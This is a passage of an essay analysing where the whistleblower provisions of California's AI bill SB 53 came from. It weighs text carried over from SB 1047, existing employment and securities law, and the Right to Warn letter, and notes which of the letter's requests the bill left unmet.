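The March draft of SB 53 contains text copied from the first bill, SB 1047. Its definition of an employee refers to "covered models" and "critical harm", terms from SB 1047 that the draft never defines. Leftover terms like these are much better evidence of borrowing than a shared idea. The signed whistleblower section has no similarly distinctive wording from the Right to Warn letter or the hearing.

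Other parts of SB 53 come from ordinary employment law. California already used the same burden-of-proof rule for employees who reported lawbreaking. In April 2025, the sponsors told the state's Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would extend "essentially the same protections" to reports of catastrophic risks and false safety claims. The phrase "specific and substantial danger" echoes the 1978 federal law that Grassley's bill also echoes.

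The anonymous channel is a better sign of the letter's influence, because the signatories had asked for one that reached the board and both California bills required it. But since the early 2000s, American companies listed on a stock exchange have had to provide an anonymous channel for complaints about accounting, so the drafters had another model.

SB 53 did least to meet the requests that set the letter apart from ordinary whistleblower law. It does not protect vested equity or public criticism, gives no role to an independent expert body, and does not clearly protect former employees. The new channel is therefore incomplete by the letter's standard, and the letter's signatories could still claim the right to go to the public.

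This pattern fits Bauer-Kahan's account of SB 1047, in which insiders persuaded her that contracts were silencing people. Lawmakers may have accepted the problem and then looked to existing law for the solution. But a missing clause does not show that nobody asked for it or that lawmakers were unconvinced. The signed definition of a covered employee omits contractors, for example, and a reader would need the earlier drafts to learn that lawmakers had once agreed to protect them.
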